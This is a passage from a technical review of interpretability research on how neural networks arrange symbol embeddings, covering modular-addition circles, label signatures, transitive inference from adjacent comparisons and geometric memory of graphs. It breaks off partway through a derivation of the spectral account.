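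A prime modulus has no smaller factors, but a wave can still narrow down the possible answers. With p = 59 and frequency 15, a wave repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so a hidden unit that responds strongly to 20 also responds strongly to 16 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency gives higher scores to one group of possible answers, and adding the scores across frequencies singles out the answer that belongs to all of these groups.

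They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a lead of about 0.16m with even odds, this reduces to m > ln n. With n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. This match is weak evidence, since other values of δ and ρ give other numbers, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. The logarithmic growth is better supported. They trained Clock-type transformers, Pizza-type transformers and plain fully connected networks with moduli from below ten to several thousand, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three.

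The comparison with remainders is looser than the name suggests. If networks computed remainders, frequencies that share a factor with the modulus should be more common than others. They were with n = 66, but over 100,000 training runs with n = 91, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were with the prime 89.

Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues are right that there is one at the level of how the frequencies work together: in every network they examined, several waves each raise the scores of a group of answers, and their sum picks out one answer. They accept that the circuits for a single frequency can be very different, as two implementations of the same search procedure can be. Zhong and colleagues are right that there are two algorithms at this lower level, and the difference has practical consequences. For example,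 predicting which sums will fail after damage to the network requires knowing whether the score depends on a − b.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, later challenged the distinction at the lower level as well. They examined the network that Zhong and colleagues had used as their example of Clock, looking at the inputs to its hidden units at one frequency. These inputs filled a disc, as the midpoints do in Pizza, and two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variance. If attention had already multiplied the two positions, the inputs would have formed a circle with a separate point for each sum.

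This is because each hidden unit receives approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). When φ and φ′ are equal, the input depends only on the sum of the two positions, which gives the disc. When they are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types. In networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention, the units mostly responded most strongly when a was close to b, and the two types were almost indistinguishable. Only fully connected networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed the torus. The researchers conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

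This makes it unlikely that attention does the multiplication in the ordinary transformer, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. The disc describes the hidden layer's inputs for the 3,481 actual pairs of numbers, while the gradients describe what would happen if an embedding moved slightly, perhaps to a position that belongs to no number. Two networks can match on all actual pairs and still respond differently to such changes.

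### Detecting the loop without a projection

Since the table usually contains several circles at once, a two-dimensional plot may miss them or mix them up. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for loops in the full set of embeddings, with moduli of 113, 149 and 197. They connected every pair of embeddings closer than some threshold, then raised it. A loop appears at one threshold and fills in at a higher one, and the difference is its persistence. A real ring produces a loop that persists longer than the many short-lived loops produced by random scatter.

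In transformers with p = 197, the persistence of the strongest loop stayed at about 0.08 while the network memorised, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it generalised. The rise came after 15,000 to 20,000 steps in networks trained on 30% of the pairs, and after 35,000 to 45,000 steps in those trained on 20%. Fully connected networks showed the same rise.

Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training answers. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20% or more, it did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the rise in persistence disappeared. The loop therefore depends on the relation between the sums and their answers.

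For a representative transformer trained on 30% of the pairs with p = 197, they also tracked accuracy with only the dominant frequencies kept and accuracy with those frequencies removed. Both changed closely with accuracy on unseen sums. This connects the frequencies to generalisation, whereas the loop measurements are purely observational, as Tang and colleagues point out. A persistent loop also contains less information than a labelled plot. The loop measure doesn't depend on which symbol is where, so it can't identify the frequency, let alone distinguish Clock from Pizza.

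*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one loop from several circles. It argues that if a network has learned that neither the order nor the grouping of additions matters, its embeddings lie on a closed helix, a single curve that winds around several circles before returning to its start. But the proof begins by placing the numbers on a continuous segment with its ends joined, so it assumes the loop and derives only its shape.

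### Circles that the network hardly uses

Nanda and colleagues' embedding table contained six strong frequencies, but the later layers used only five. The sixth would look as orderly as the others in a suitable projection, but it did not contribute significantly to the answers. Zhong and colleagues found the same with their extra circles. In the network with fixed attention, the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for the three extra ones alone. They suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and remained after weight decay simplified the rest of the network.

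A clean circle is good evidence that the embedding table encodes the numbers modulo p, in one of the circular orders that the addition table allows. This rules out a network that memorises each sum with unrelated vectors. But the circle doesn't show whether the network multiplies the positions or averages them, which sums are most fragile, or whether the later layers use the circle at all. Researchers needed gradients, ablations and changes to the embedding table to find out.

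Dismissing every projection that lacks such an analysis would be too strict. Nanda and colleagues say that theirs took a great deal of manual work, even for a one-layer network and a task that mathematicians understand completely. Researchers still disagree about what the ordinary transformer does in its attention layer. Paccanaro and Hinton's test with the missing number 10 was good evidence that the layout encoded arithmetic, and it did not depend on knowing every step of the calculation, although the designers had fixed that calculation in advance.

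## Did the training targets already contain the order?

The answers taken together may contain an order even if it appears in neither the input code nor any single answer. For small arithmetic tasks, one can check this by counting, without training a network.

### The answers that go with each symbol

Yao and colleagues define the label signature of a symbol as the distribution of correct answers over all the examples in which it occurs. These are the answers for the symbols 0 to 4 when each is added to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn:

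| Symbol | Ordinary addition | Mean | Addition modulo 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Under ordinary addition, the mean answer of symbol x is x + 2, so sorting the symbols by their mean answers puts them in numerical order. A network whose answers are arbitrary symbols can't use the mean, because nothing marks 6 as larger than 2. But the overlaps between the symbols' answers contain the same order. The symbols 0 and 1 share four of their five answers, 0 and 2 share three, and 0 and 4 share only one. The cosine similarity of two signatures is 1 − |x − y|/5, however the answers are named.

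The squared distance between two signatures is therefore proportional to the gap between the numbers, as in a random walk, and PCA produces the same kind of arch. For these five signatures, the first component accounts for 65% of the variance and puts the symbols in perfect order, while the second accounts for 18%.

In addition modulo 5, each symbol gives every answer exactly once when paired with the five symbols in turn. All five symbols therefore have the same distribution of answers, so no statistic of single symbols can put 3 nearer to 4 than to 1. Any order has to come from combinations of symbols.

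### Early embeddings follow the label signatures

At the start of training, the update to a symbol's embedding is roughly the average of the output vectors of its answers, weighted by how often each answer occurs. The output vectors start out random and nearly perpendicular, so two symbols' embeddings become similar to the extent that the symbols share answers. Effects that depend on the other symbol in the sum contain that symbol's embedding as an extra factor, which is tiny at first if the starting values are small. Yao and colleagues prove that each additional context symbol weakens an early effect by about one more such factor.

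They first tested this on a task with no rule. One symbol appeared in 2,601 examples, and they drew the answers at random from a uniform, normal, Poisson or exponential distribution. After 200 passes through the data, the answer probabilities computed from that symbol's embedding alone closely matched the chosen distribution. Agreement with a label signature therefore isn't evidence that a network has found a rule.

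They then trained networks on the numbers 1 to 20 with three operations. After 100 passes, the similarities between embeddings closely followed those between signatures in all three tasks. The layouts were quite different from task to task, with addition giving an ordered curve.

With absolute differences, 1 and 20 have identical signatures, since each has one number at every distance from 0 to 19. The signatures of 2 and 19 also match, as do those of 3 and 18, and so on, so the early layout folds the number line in half. Multiplication gave clusters such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and {3, 6, 12}. A number and its double share 10 of their 20 products, while the neighbours 7 and 8 share only 2.

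In a language model, the target is the next token, so the simplest label signature is the distribution of tokens that follow a given one. Yao and colleagues computed these distributions from a corpus of 36 billion tokens. After projection, the numbers lay along a path in roughly numerical order, and the weekdays formed a cycle. Like the co-occurrence counts discussed earlier, these statistics contain the order before any network is trained. Yao and colleagues also compared embeddings with next-token distributions for the 200 most frequent tokens, using a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on the same corpus. The match rose quickly, peaked early, then fell and levelled off.

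### Order from combinations of symbols

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, separated the possible sources of order in an earlier experiment. Each input contained a number from the range 101 to 140 and two from 11 to 20, and the researchers examined the order of the smaller numbers. They compared three versions of the task:

| Version | Answers that go with each small number | Large numbers that go with each small number |
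|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | Differ | Same |
| Addition, with large numbers chosen to keep the range of answers fixed | Same | Differ |
| Addition modulo 40 | Same | Same |

In a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, the small numbers became ordered in all three versions, soonest in the first. A linear network learned the first two versions but failed on the third, where its embeddings came to point in nearly the same direction. So a network can find order that is absent from both kinds of pair statistics, but only if it can combine symbols nonlinearly.

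Yao and colleagues tested the last point with networks whose hidden units raise their input to the power K. The networks failed on sums of two, three or four numbers modulo 50 whenever K was smaller than the number of terms in the sum.

The lack of information in single symbols also slows learning. Networks trained to add numbers from 1 to 20 modulo M took thousands of passes to reach 95% accuracy on the training data when M was 4, 5, 10 or 20, but typically a few hundred for other values of M. Those four values divide 20, so each remainder is equally common and every symbol has a uniform signature.

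With M = 7, multiples of 7 are slightly rarer than numbers with any other remainder, so each symbol has one slightly rarer answer. This difference distinguishes the remainders but doesn't order them. It seems to be enough to get learning started.

#### The later split between odd and even

Yao and colleagues also tracked training on ordinary addition of the numbers 1 to 40 for longer. After 100 passes the embeddings formed an ordered curve, and after 1,100 they had also split into odd and even numbers. The label signatures don't contain this split, because half of every number's 40 answers are even. The split appears in the answers once the other number is taken into account, because adding an even number keeps even numbers even and odd numbers odd.

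To compare the embeddings with such combinations, they used the joint distribution of the answer and the other number. They took a weighted sum of the distributions, with one weight for each possible other number, and chose the weights that best reproduced the similarities between embeddings. Late in training, the weighted sums matched the embeddings much better than the label signatures did.

For addition modulo 40, however, a good fit confirms that the inner products of the embeddings depend only on the gap between numbers around the ring. It can't explain which numbers end up next to each other, because with suitable weights the method can reproduce any table of inner products that has this property.

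In the network shown, neighbours on the ring differed by 19 (1, 20, 39 and so on), and consecutive numbers were 171° apart, almost on opposite sides. Across ten runs that differed only in the random seed, the best-matching frequency and the layout both varied. The same happened for ordinary addition, so the split between odd and even is one of several possible late patterns.

### Maximum, median, product and a shuffled sum

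*Small Models, Smarter Learning* compares tasks using small transformers that solve nested expressions step by step. Each number is a single symbol, and sums and products are modulo n.

| Task | Pattern in the averaged embeddings |
|---|---|
| Maximum, median | Numerical order |
| Product, n not prime | Order, a strong odd-even split for n = 20, and clusters by remainder for divisors of n |
| Product, n prime | No clusters by remainder |
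| Sum | Weak and noisy, with an approximate odd-even split for n = 26 |
| Maximum, median and sum together | Clear structure, with a prominent odd-even split |

Label signatures explain some of these results. Modulo 20, an even number times anything is even, so even and odd numbers have different signatures. With a prime modulus, multiplying any nonzero number by every number gives each answer equally often, so all nonzero numbers have the same signature. But signatures don't explain why products also gave numerical order, since 3 and 7 have identical signatures modulo 20.

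The maximum is more complicated. For the symbols 0 to 4, the answers for 0 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, those for 3 are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and those for 4 are always 4. Sorting the symbols by how concentrated their answers are gives the numerical order. But neighbouring symbols don't have especially similar answers. The cosine similarity between their answer counts is 0.24 for 3 and 4, and 0.45 for 0 and 4. A smooth number line in the embeddings must therefore also depend on which pairs of symbols produce each answer.

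A task can depend on the order of numbers even when their label signatures don't contain that order. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a command symbol asks for either the larger or the smaller of two numbers, with equal probability. When a number appears, it is the answer slightly more than half the time, and all other answers are equally likely, so the signatures of any two numbers are equally similar. Only the signatures of the commands contain the order, because large answers are more common after "larger". The sum of the signatures of the command and the two numbers is enough to identify the correct answer. A network could therefore solve this task without a number line in its number embeddings.

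#### Shuffling the addition table

To test whether arithmetic structure matters, *Small Models, Smarter Learning* replaces the addition table with a shuffled one. The shuffled table keeps a + b equal to b + a but otherwise assigns the answers at random. Two sums that both equal 7 in the original table can have different answers in the shuffled one, so the shuffle does more than rename the numbers.

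The shuffled addition table was nearly as hard to learn as real addition. Also training on maximum and median tasks made real addition much easier to learn but shuffled addition harder. The paper gives conflicting figures for the mixed networks' accuracy on shuffled sums: 60% in the main text and about 20% in the appendix. With either figure, an embedding ordered for comparing numbers helps with real sums but hinders learning arbitrary ones.

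The shuffled table is a less clean control for the embeddings. The main text reports neither order nor a split between odd and even, but the appendix describes a partial order and, for n = 26, a noisy odd-even split on the third and fourth components. A random table should not systematically produce either pattern. They could be due to chance, or something else in the generated expressions could depend on the numerals. Comparing the embeddings with randomly relabelled copies would help distinguish these explanations.

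Order can also come from earlier training. The researchers trained a small network on maximum and median, then gradually switched to addition alone. The network could no longer do the first two tasks, but it kept their structured embeddings and learned addition at a seventh of the size needed by a network trained only on addition. Examining only the final training data would therefore miss the source of that structure.

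### What an addition table cannot determine

Multiplying Paccanaro and Hinton's ten numbers by 3 left their table of sums unchanged. For sums modulo a prime p, multiplying every symbol by any number k from 1 to p − 1 does the same, because

ka + kb = k(a + b)  (mod p)

With p = 5 and k = 2, for example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 + 4 = 1. No two symbols become the same, so the complete table contains the same sums as before. By the renaming argument, any amount of training on this table from random starting weights is just as likely to produce a circle in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 as one in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

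There are p − 1 choices of k, but k and −k give the same circle in opposite directions, so there are (p − 1)/2 circular orders, or 56 for p = 113. This is also the number of independent nonconstant frequencies in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). All of these orders represent addition equally well, because adding a given number is a fixed rotation on each circle.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* explains that the step between neighbours on the circle for frequency f is the number d for which fd leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Neighbours on those circles are 8, 42, 11, 35 and 50 apart, respectively, so none of the five has the counting order.

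Anyone who knows which symbol is 1 can still recover the counting order by starting there and repeatedly adding 1. But nothing in the table distinguishes one nonzero symbol from another. If the answers have their own output vectors, the table doesn't identify 0 either, because adding r to every input and 2r to every answer preserves all the sums.

Other tasks leave different things open:

| Task, with separate output vectors for the answers | What the complete data can determine |
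|---|---|
| Maximum of two numbers | The order, including which end is larger |
| Ordinary addition of 0 to n − 1 | The order, but not its direction |
| Addition modulo 113 | A family of 56 circular orders |
| Multiplication modulo 7, without 0 | The circular order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, but not its start or direction |

In the last row, each number is 3 times the one before, modulo 7. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) constructs a network for modular multiplication from waves that run over the numbers in this kind of order. So the numbers 1 to 6 can have different correct layouts, depending on the operation.

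Having few symmetries doesn't guarantee an order, either. A shuffled addition table usually has only the symmetry between the first and second numbers, which the shuffling was designed to preserve. It can give every symbol a distinct role without placing 7 next to 8.

#### How one circle wins

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice among the 56 circles in each run to the random starting weights. In the paper's two-layer networks, every hidden unit begins with a random mixture of all frequencies. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its phase in the output weights is closer to twice its phase in the input weights. The frequency with the best combination of the two eventually dominates the unit.

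*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, with p = 23 and 512 hidden units, each of the 11 frequencies dominated some units. The units were split almost evenly among the frequencies, as expected if the data favour none of them.

This variation could also erase structure from averages over many networks, such as those in *Small Models, Smarter Learning*. If each network learned different circles, the average would be nearly flat even if every network had a clear layout. This may partly explain why the pattern for sums looks so weak there.

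Incomplete data can break the symmetry. In Yao and Xu's task modulo 40, the small numbers came only from 11 to 20. Once the answer and one small number are fixed, the large number must be one of ten consecutive numbers, with 101 following 140. Raising that small number by 1 shifts this window by one place, so neighbouring small numbers share nine of their ten possible large numbers. This range therefore favoured the counting order, which the full addition table doesn't. Leaving out random pairs, as most grokking experiments do, breaks the symmetry in each run but favours no particular order on average.

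### Stated, implied or added

These cases suggest three different answers to whether the targets contained the order. The order is explicit if a single target contains it or if the loss function measures distances along it. Numerical targets with a squared-error loss meet the second condition, because predicting 8 when the answer is 7 gives a smaller loss than predicting 93. Kitouni and colleagues made the number line explicit when they used the numbers of protons and neutrons as targets in their nuclear networks.

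The training targets jointly imply an order if someone could work it out from the whole dataset without training a network, and if every renaming of the symbols that preserves the data also preserves the order. Ordinary addition implies the number line in this sense, and counting answers is enough to find it. Modular addition implies the family of circles but doesn't single out one of them, and finding the family requires whole sums.

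Any feature of the embeddings that changes with the random seed, the optimiser or the weight decay, while the data stay the same, comes from the learner. One example is the spacing of 19 between neighbours in the ring modulo 40. Repeating the training with new seeds is the easiest check, but it can miss an effect that the optimiser produces in every run. For example, the turns of the nuclear helix disappeared only when Kitouni and colleagues removed the weight decay, while the continuous curve remained.

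## How facts about neighbours produce a global layout

A full addition table pairs every number with every other, so even distant numbers occur together in some example. In other tasks, each example covers only two neighbours in an order or a graph. Networks trained on such examples can still arrange all the symbols correctly and answer questions about distant pairs.

### Training on adjacent comparisons

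Transitive inference means concluding that A comes before C from the facts that A comes before B and B before C. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, tested single-layer transformers on this task, using a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 symbols. The network receives two symbols and has to answer "before" or "after". The training set contains only adjacent pairs, each in both directions. With 15 symbols, there are 28 training examples, and the test set is the other 182 ordered pairs.

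Statistics for individual symbols hardly help here. When a symbol from the middle of the order comes first in a pair, the answer is "before" for one of its neighbours and "after" for the other. Only a symbol at either end of the order gets the same answer every time.

The networks fitted the training pairs almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, together with the share of variance on the first principal component. When accuracy on distant pairs peaked, the correlation between a symbol's true rank and its coordinate on that component was 0.96 for 15 symbols. The network's confidence, measured as the difference between its scores for the right and wrong answers, grew steadily with the distance between the two symbols. People and animals also find distant comparisons easier.

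With further training, accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance on the first component both fell again. Singh used the test pairs to pick the best point in training and tuned the weight decay for each number of symbols, so the correlation of 0.96 is for the network at its best rather than at the end of training. It is still far above chance. For 15 symbols, chance typically gives a correlation of about 0.27, positive or negative.

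### One score per symbol

Suppose the network gives each symbol i a score sᵢ and answers "before" whenever the second symbol has the higher score. If it gets all the adjacent pairs right, then s₀ < s₁ < s₂ < …, so it gets every distant pair right too. The difference between two distant scores is the sum of the gaps between adjacent scores along the way, which explains why confidence grows with distance. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) contrasts comparing stored ranks in this way with stepping through the chain from one item to the other.

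A small calculation shows how gradient descent can find such scores. Let the loss for an adjacent pair with gap g be log(1 + e^(−g)), the usual loss for a choice between two answers. Its gradient pushes the two scores apart with strength

p = 1/(1 + e^g)

which is ½ when the scores are equal and falls as the gap widens. Start five symbols at a score of zero. The three inner symbols are pushed equally in both directions, so only the ends move. With a step size of 1, the scores after one step are −0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The outer gaps have widened and now push less, which upsets the balance for the next symbols in. After two steps the scores are −0.88, −0.12, 0, 0.12 and 0.88, and all five symbols are in order.

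The order therefore spreads inwards from the ends, even though each example compares only two neighbours. While the gaps are small, the scores follow the same equation as heat spreading along a rod, and the time they take to even out grows with the square of the number of symbols.

### Why the line is evenly spaced

Singh explains the shape of the layout by weight decay. The argument assumes that the network reads a symbol's score as the inner product of its embedding hᵢ with a fixed unit vector w. It also assumes that weight decay selects the smallest embeddings that keep neighbouring scores at least a margin γ apart:

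minimise Σ ‖hᵢ‖² subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Each embedding has a part along w and a part perpendicular to it, so its squared length is sᵢ² plus the squared length of the perpendicular part. The constraints involve only the scores, so a perpendicular part adds to the total squared length without helping to satisfy them. At the minimum, the perpendicular parts are therefore zero, and all the embeddings lie on one line.

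The spacing follows from an identity for N scores with mean m:

Σ sᵢ² = N m² + (1/N) Σ (sⱼ − sᵢ)²

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i < j. The first term is smallest when the mean is zero. Each difference sⱼ − sᵢ is at least (j − i)γ, and an evenly spaced line reaches all of these lower bounds at once. The minimum is therefore

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

For five symbols and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

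In the paper's own proof, Singh assumes that one gap is wider than γ and shows that moving the symbols on either side of it closer together lowers the sum of squares. The paper mistakenly describes this move as widening the gap, but the conclusion is correct.

### Why the ends stretch outwards

In the trained networks, the symbols at the two ends lie further out than they would on an evenly spaced line. Singh attributes this to an end symbol being constrained by only one neighbour, while a middle symbol is constrained by two, so the ends can supposedly drift outwards with a smaller penalty. But the minimum above already includes this difference, and it is evenly spaced. Moving an end symbol further out satisfies no additional constraint and increases its squared score.

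The stretching does follow if the logistic loss replaces the fixed margin. The quantity to minimise is then

Σ log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) + (μ/2) Σ sᵢ²

where gₖ is the gap between symbols k and k + 1, and μ is the strength of the weight decay. At the minimum, the pushes on each symbol balance the penalty:

pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ = μ sᵢ

with no push from beyond either end. Adding up these equations for all the symbols above gap k cancels every push except the one across that gap, leaving

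pₖ = μ × (the sum of all scores above gap k)

The scores add up to zero, with the negative ones below the middle of the order and the positive ones above it. The sum on the right is therefore largest near the middle and smallest at the outermost gaps. A stronger push makes a gap narrower, so the gaps are narrow in the middle and wide at the ends.

For five symbols with inner gaps a and outer gaps b, the conditions are 1/(1 + e^a) = μ(2a + b) and 1/(1 + e^b) = μ(a + b).

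| Strength of weight decay, μ | Inner gaps | Outer gaps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| 0.001 | 4.31 | 4.70 | 1.09 |

As the penalty weakens, all the gaps grow, but the difference between them stays near 0.4, so they become more even relative to their size. Unfinished training could also stretch the ends of the line, since the order spreads inwards from the ends.

Neither account explains why the layout later deteriorates. If weight decay favours the line, continued training should preserve it. Singh acknowledges that the proof describes the best solution, not the path training takes. A real network also has other weights to shrink and other ways to fit 28 examples, so the network with the smallest weights overall may not have the smallest embeddings.

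### Where the ranks come from

The proof assumes that the network compares scores, but a network could instead memorise the answer to each training pair. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of why learning systems generalise on this task. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extends it to orders with exceptions, using a model in which the item vectors and the hidden layer stay fixed and training adjusts only the output weights.

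Such a model answers a new pair by adding up contributions from the training pairs, weighted by similarity. Two pairs can be identical, share one item in the same position, or share nothing. An unseen pair (j, k) is never identical to a training pair, so its answer consists of a part that depends on j and a part that depends on k. Every training pair also occurs in reverse with the opposite answer, which gives the sum the form

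rⱼ − rₖ

The model therefore answers every unseen pair by a difference of ranks, although nobody built ranks into it.

How well this works depends on how the hidden layer combines the items. In a purely additive representation, sharing one item adds half as much similarity as sharing both, and the model relies on ranks alone. In a purely conjunctive one, sharing a single item adds nothing, so all the ranks are zero and the model is a lookup table that can't generalise. On Cheng and Lippl's scale from 0 (additive) to 1 (conjunctive), a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units is at about 0.15.

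Adding a contradictory comparison shows that the ranks depend on all the comparisons together. Suppose the training pairs put A before B, B before C, C before D, D before E, and E before C. The differences in rank around the loop C, D, E must add up to zero, so no ranking can satisfy all three comparisons. The additive model gives C, D and E the same rank and gets their comparisons wrong, but it still puts A and B in the correct order relative to any items after the loop.

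In this model, the item vectors stay fixed during training. The model can still order a whole series of items because the ranks are in the output weights, even though the embedding table contains no order. Correct answers about distant pairs therefore don't imply an ordered table. For a line like Singh's to appear, training must also change the embeddings.

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in two-layer transformers. They used seven items, each represented by image features of a handwritten character, and assigned the ranks at random. When the order stayed the same throughout training, networks trained on adjacent pairs also answered distant pairs better than chance. Accuracy was higher for pairs further apart in the order and for pairs that included an end item. Geerts and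 colleagues attribute this to additive ranks and a preference for small weights.

They applied PCA to the final-layer vectors for pairs of items, not to an embedding table. The first component explained about 41% of the variance and ordered the pairs by signed distance, from −6 to +6.

The result differed when each sequence had a new order and the prompt listed its adjacent pairs. Networks trained to answer questions about adjacent pairs learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. They did better than chance on distant pairs only if the pair included an end item. Networks of the same kind that had first learned linear regression from examples in the prompt did answer distant pairs. The same local facts can lead to a ranking or to a lookup, depending on where the network gets them and what it has learned before.

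### Finding paths in a memorised graph

Unlike an order, which has only two directions, a graph can branch at every node. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to memorise graphs one edge at a time in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Each node is an arbitrary symbol. The prompt is one node, with no other information about the graph, and the target is a node joined to it.

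The main test uses path-star graphs, in which many separate paths lead out from one root. One such graph has 10,000 paths and about 50,000 nodes. The network trains on every edge in both directions. For 75% of the paths, it also trains to output the full path from the root when given the last node. It is then tested on the remaining paths, whose edges it has seen only individually.

The first node after the root is the difficult one to predict, because on the largest graph the network has to choose among 10,000 neighbours of the root using only the name of a node several edges away. From there, each path continues without branching. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore trained some networks to predict only the first node, so that nothing in the path questions revealed the nodes in between. These networks still answered questions about unseen paths, with up to 100% accuracy on some graphs.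 Both transformers and Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, could do the task.

When the prompt describes the graph instead, networks trained in the same way fail even with a few short paths. Geerts and colleagues found a similar contrast between facts stored in the weights and facts given in the prompt.

#### Two ways to store an edge

Associative memory stores the edges in a matrix W between the embeddings. The score for going from node u to node v is

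Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b)

and Φ(u) is the embedding of u. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, the score is close to 1 for nodes joined by an edge and close to 0 for all others. The embeddings serve only as labels, and a projection of them shows nothing about the graph.

To trace a path from end to beginning, the network would have to apply this lookup once for every edge. With feedback only on the final result, it would have to find the right sequence of lookups among exponentially many possibilities as the path gets longer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues infer this difficulty from results on related tasks and haven't proved it for this one.

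In geometric memory, the edges are stored in the embeddings themselves. In its simplest form, the score is

Φ(u) · Φ(v)

so nodes joined by an edge need similar vectors. Each edge draws two nodes together, and a chain of edges draws together nodes that never occur in the same example. Finding the start of a path then takes a single comparison: the right neighbour of the root is the one whose vector is most similar to that of the end node.

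The trained embeddings fit this account. The first and last nodes of the same path had more similar embeddings than nodes of different paths, even for paths that occurred in no training question. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values, a transformer hadn't learned to find paths after 50,000 passes through the data. This failure supports the account but can't prove that the task requires ordered embeddings.

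Projections of the embeddings are weaker evidence of a global layout than the similarities between them. Suppose a table has one row per node and one column per edge, with a 1 for the two nodes that the edge joins and a 0 for all others. In a ring, neighbours have a cosine similarity of ½ and all other pairs have 0, so the table encodes only local facts. Yet when the ring has 15 nodes, they form a perfect circle on the first two principal components, which explain 29% of the variance, much as accurate short distances are enough to produce a horseshoe. In the transformer that learned such a ring, similarity declined gradually towards the opposite node, and a purely local table can't produce that gradual decline.

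### Explanations that fail

An associative lookup would fit the edges just as well as a geometric layout, so something else must explain why the model learns the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues test four possible explanations and reject them all.

A network can organise its embeddings without training on questions about paths. When networks were trained on the edges alone, the nodes of each path still had similar embeddings, and the pattern was even clearer in Mamba than in the transformer. Further training on path questions then gave high accuracy on unseen paths, but only briefly before it collapsed. Even this brief success shows that the edges alone had given the embedding table useful global information.

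The network also has enough room to store the edges as a lookup table. Earlier theory suggests that a layer of width m, with about m² parameters, can store roughly m² associations. At a width of 384, that is about 147,000 associations, and the graph has only about 50,000 edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained small networks with frozen random embeddings and only one trainable layer between them. These networks memorised every edge, which they could only have done by lookup. The geometry appeared when the same architecture was trained with trainable embeddings.

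The results rule out another possibility, that gradient descent always finds a geometry sooner than a lookup. A wide network with frozen embeddings learned a lookup in two training steps, whereas a geometry took about 100 steps in the main comparison and about 200 in some others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the lookup needed frozen embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometry to form. The lookup also needed several hundred steps in narrower networks, so the results don't show that every network stores a lookup before it develops a geometry.

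The last candidate explanation is that a geometry describes the data more compactly than a lookup, but the two take similar amounts of storage when the graph is sparse. A rule is much shorter than a list of cases in most learning problems, whereas a sparse graph has only about as many edges to list as it has nodes to position. For a ring of 1,000 nodes, a lookup takes about 10,000 bits if it stores each edge in one direction and 20,000 if it stores both, while two coordinates per node take about 18,000. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that the two forms of storage differ by a factor of at most about two, both in bits and in the size of the weights.

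A perfect circle can even require larger weights than a lookup. For a ring of 15 nodes, suppose each true neighbour has to score at least 1 more than any other node except the prompt itself. A lookup matrix for both directions then has squared entries that add up to 30. On a circle, neighbours are 24° apart and the next-nearest nodes are 48° apart, so the squared radius must be at least 1/(cos 24° − cos 48°), or about 4.1. The squared entries of all 15 embeddings then add up to at least about 61.

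Researchers have also found that gradient descent tends to fill in the missing entries of a table in the simplest way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the geometry either, because a network trained on all the edges has no missing entries to fill in. They leave open whether a subtler measure of simplicity would explain it.

### The spectral account

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the layers between the embeddings and the output. The score for two nodes is then the inner product of their embeddings, as in Node2Vec, a standard method for embedding graphs. They gave each embedding 100 dimensions, more than there were nodes, and used no weight decay. When the graph was a ring, the embeddings still ended up on a circle in only two dimensions.

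Each training step changes the embedding table V by a small multiple of CV, where

C = (Q − P) + (Q − P)ᵀ

Q contains the correct probabilities, which are ½ for each of the two neighbours on a ring, and P contains the model's predicted probabilities. Learning stops when CV is zero, which can happen even if P never equals Q.

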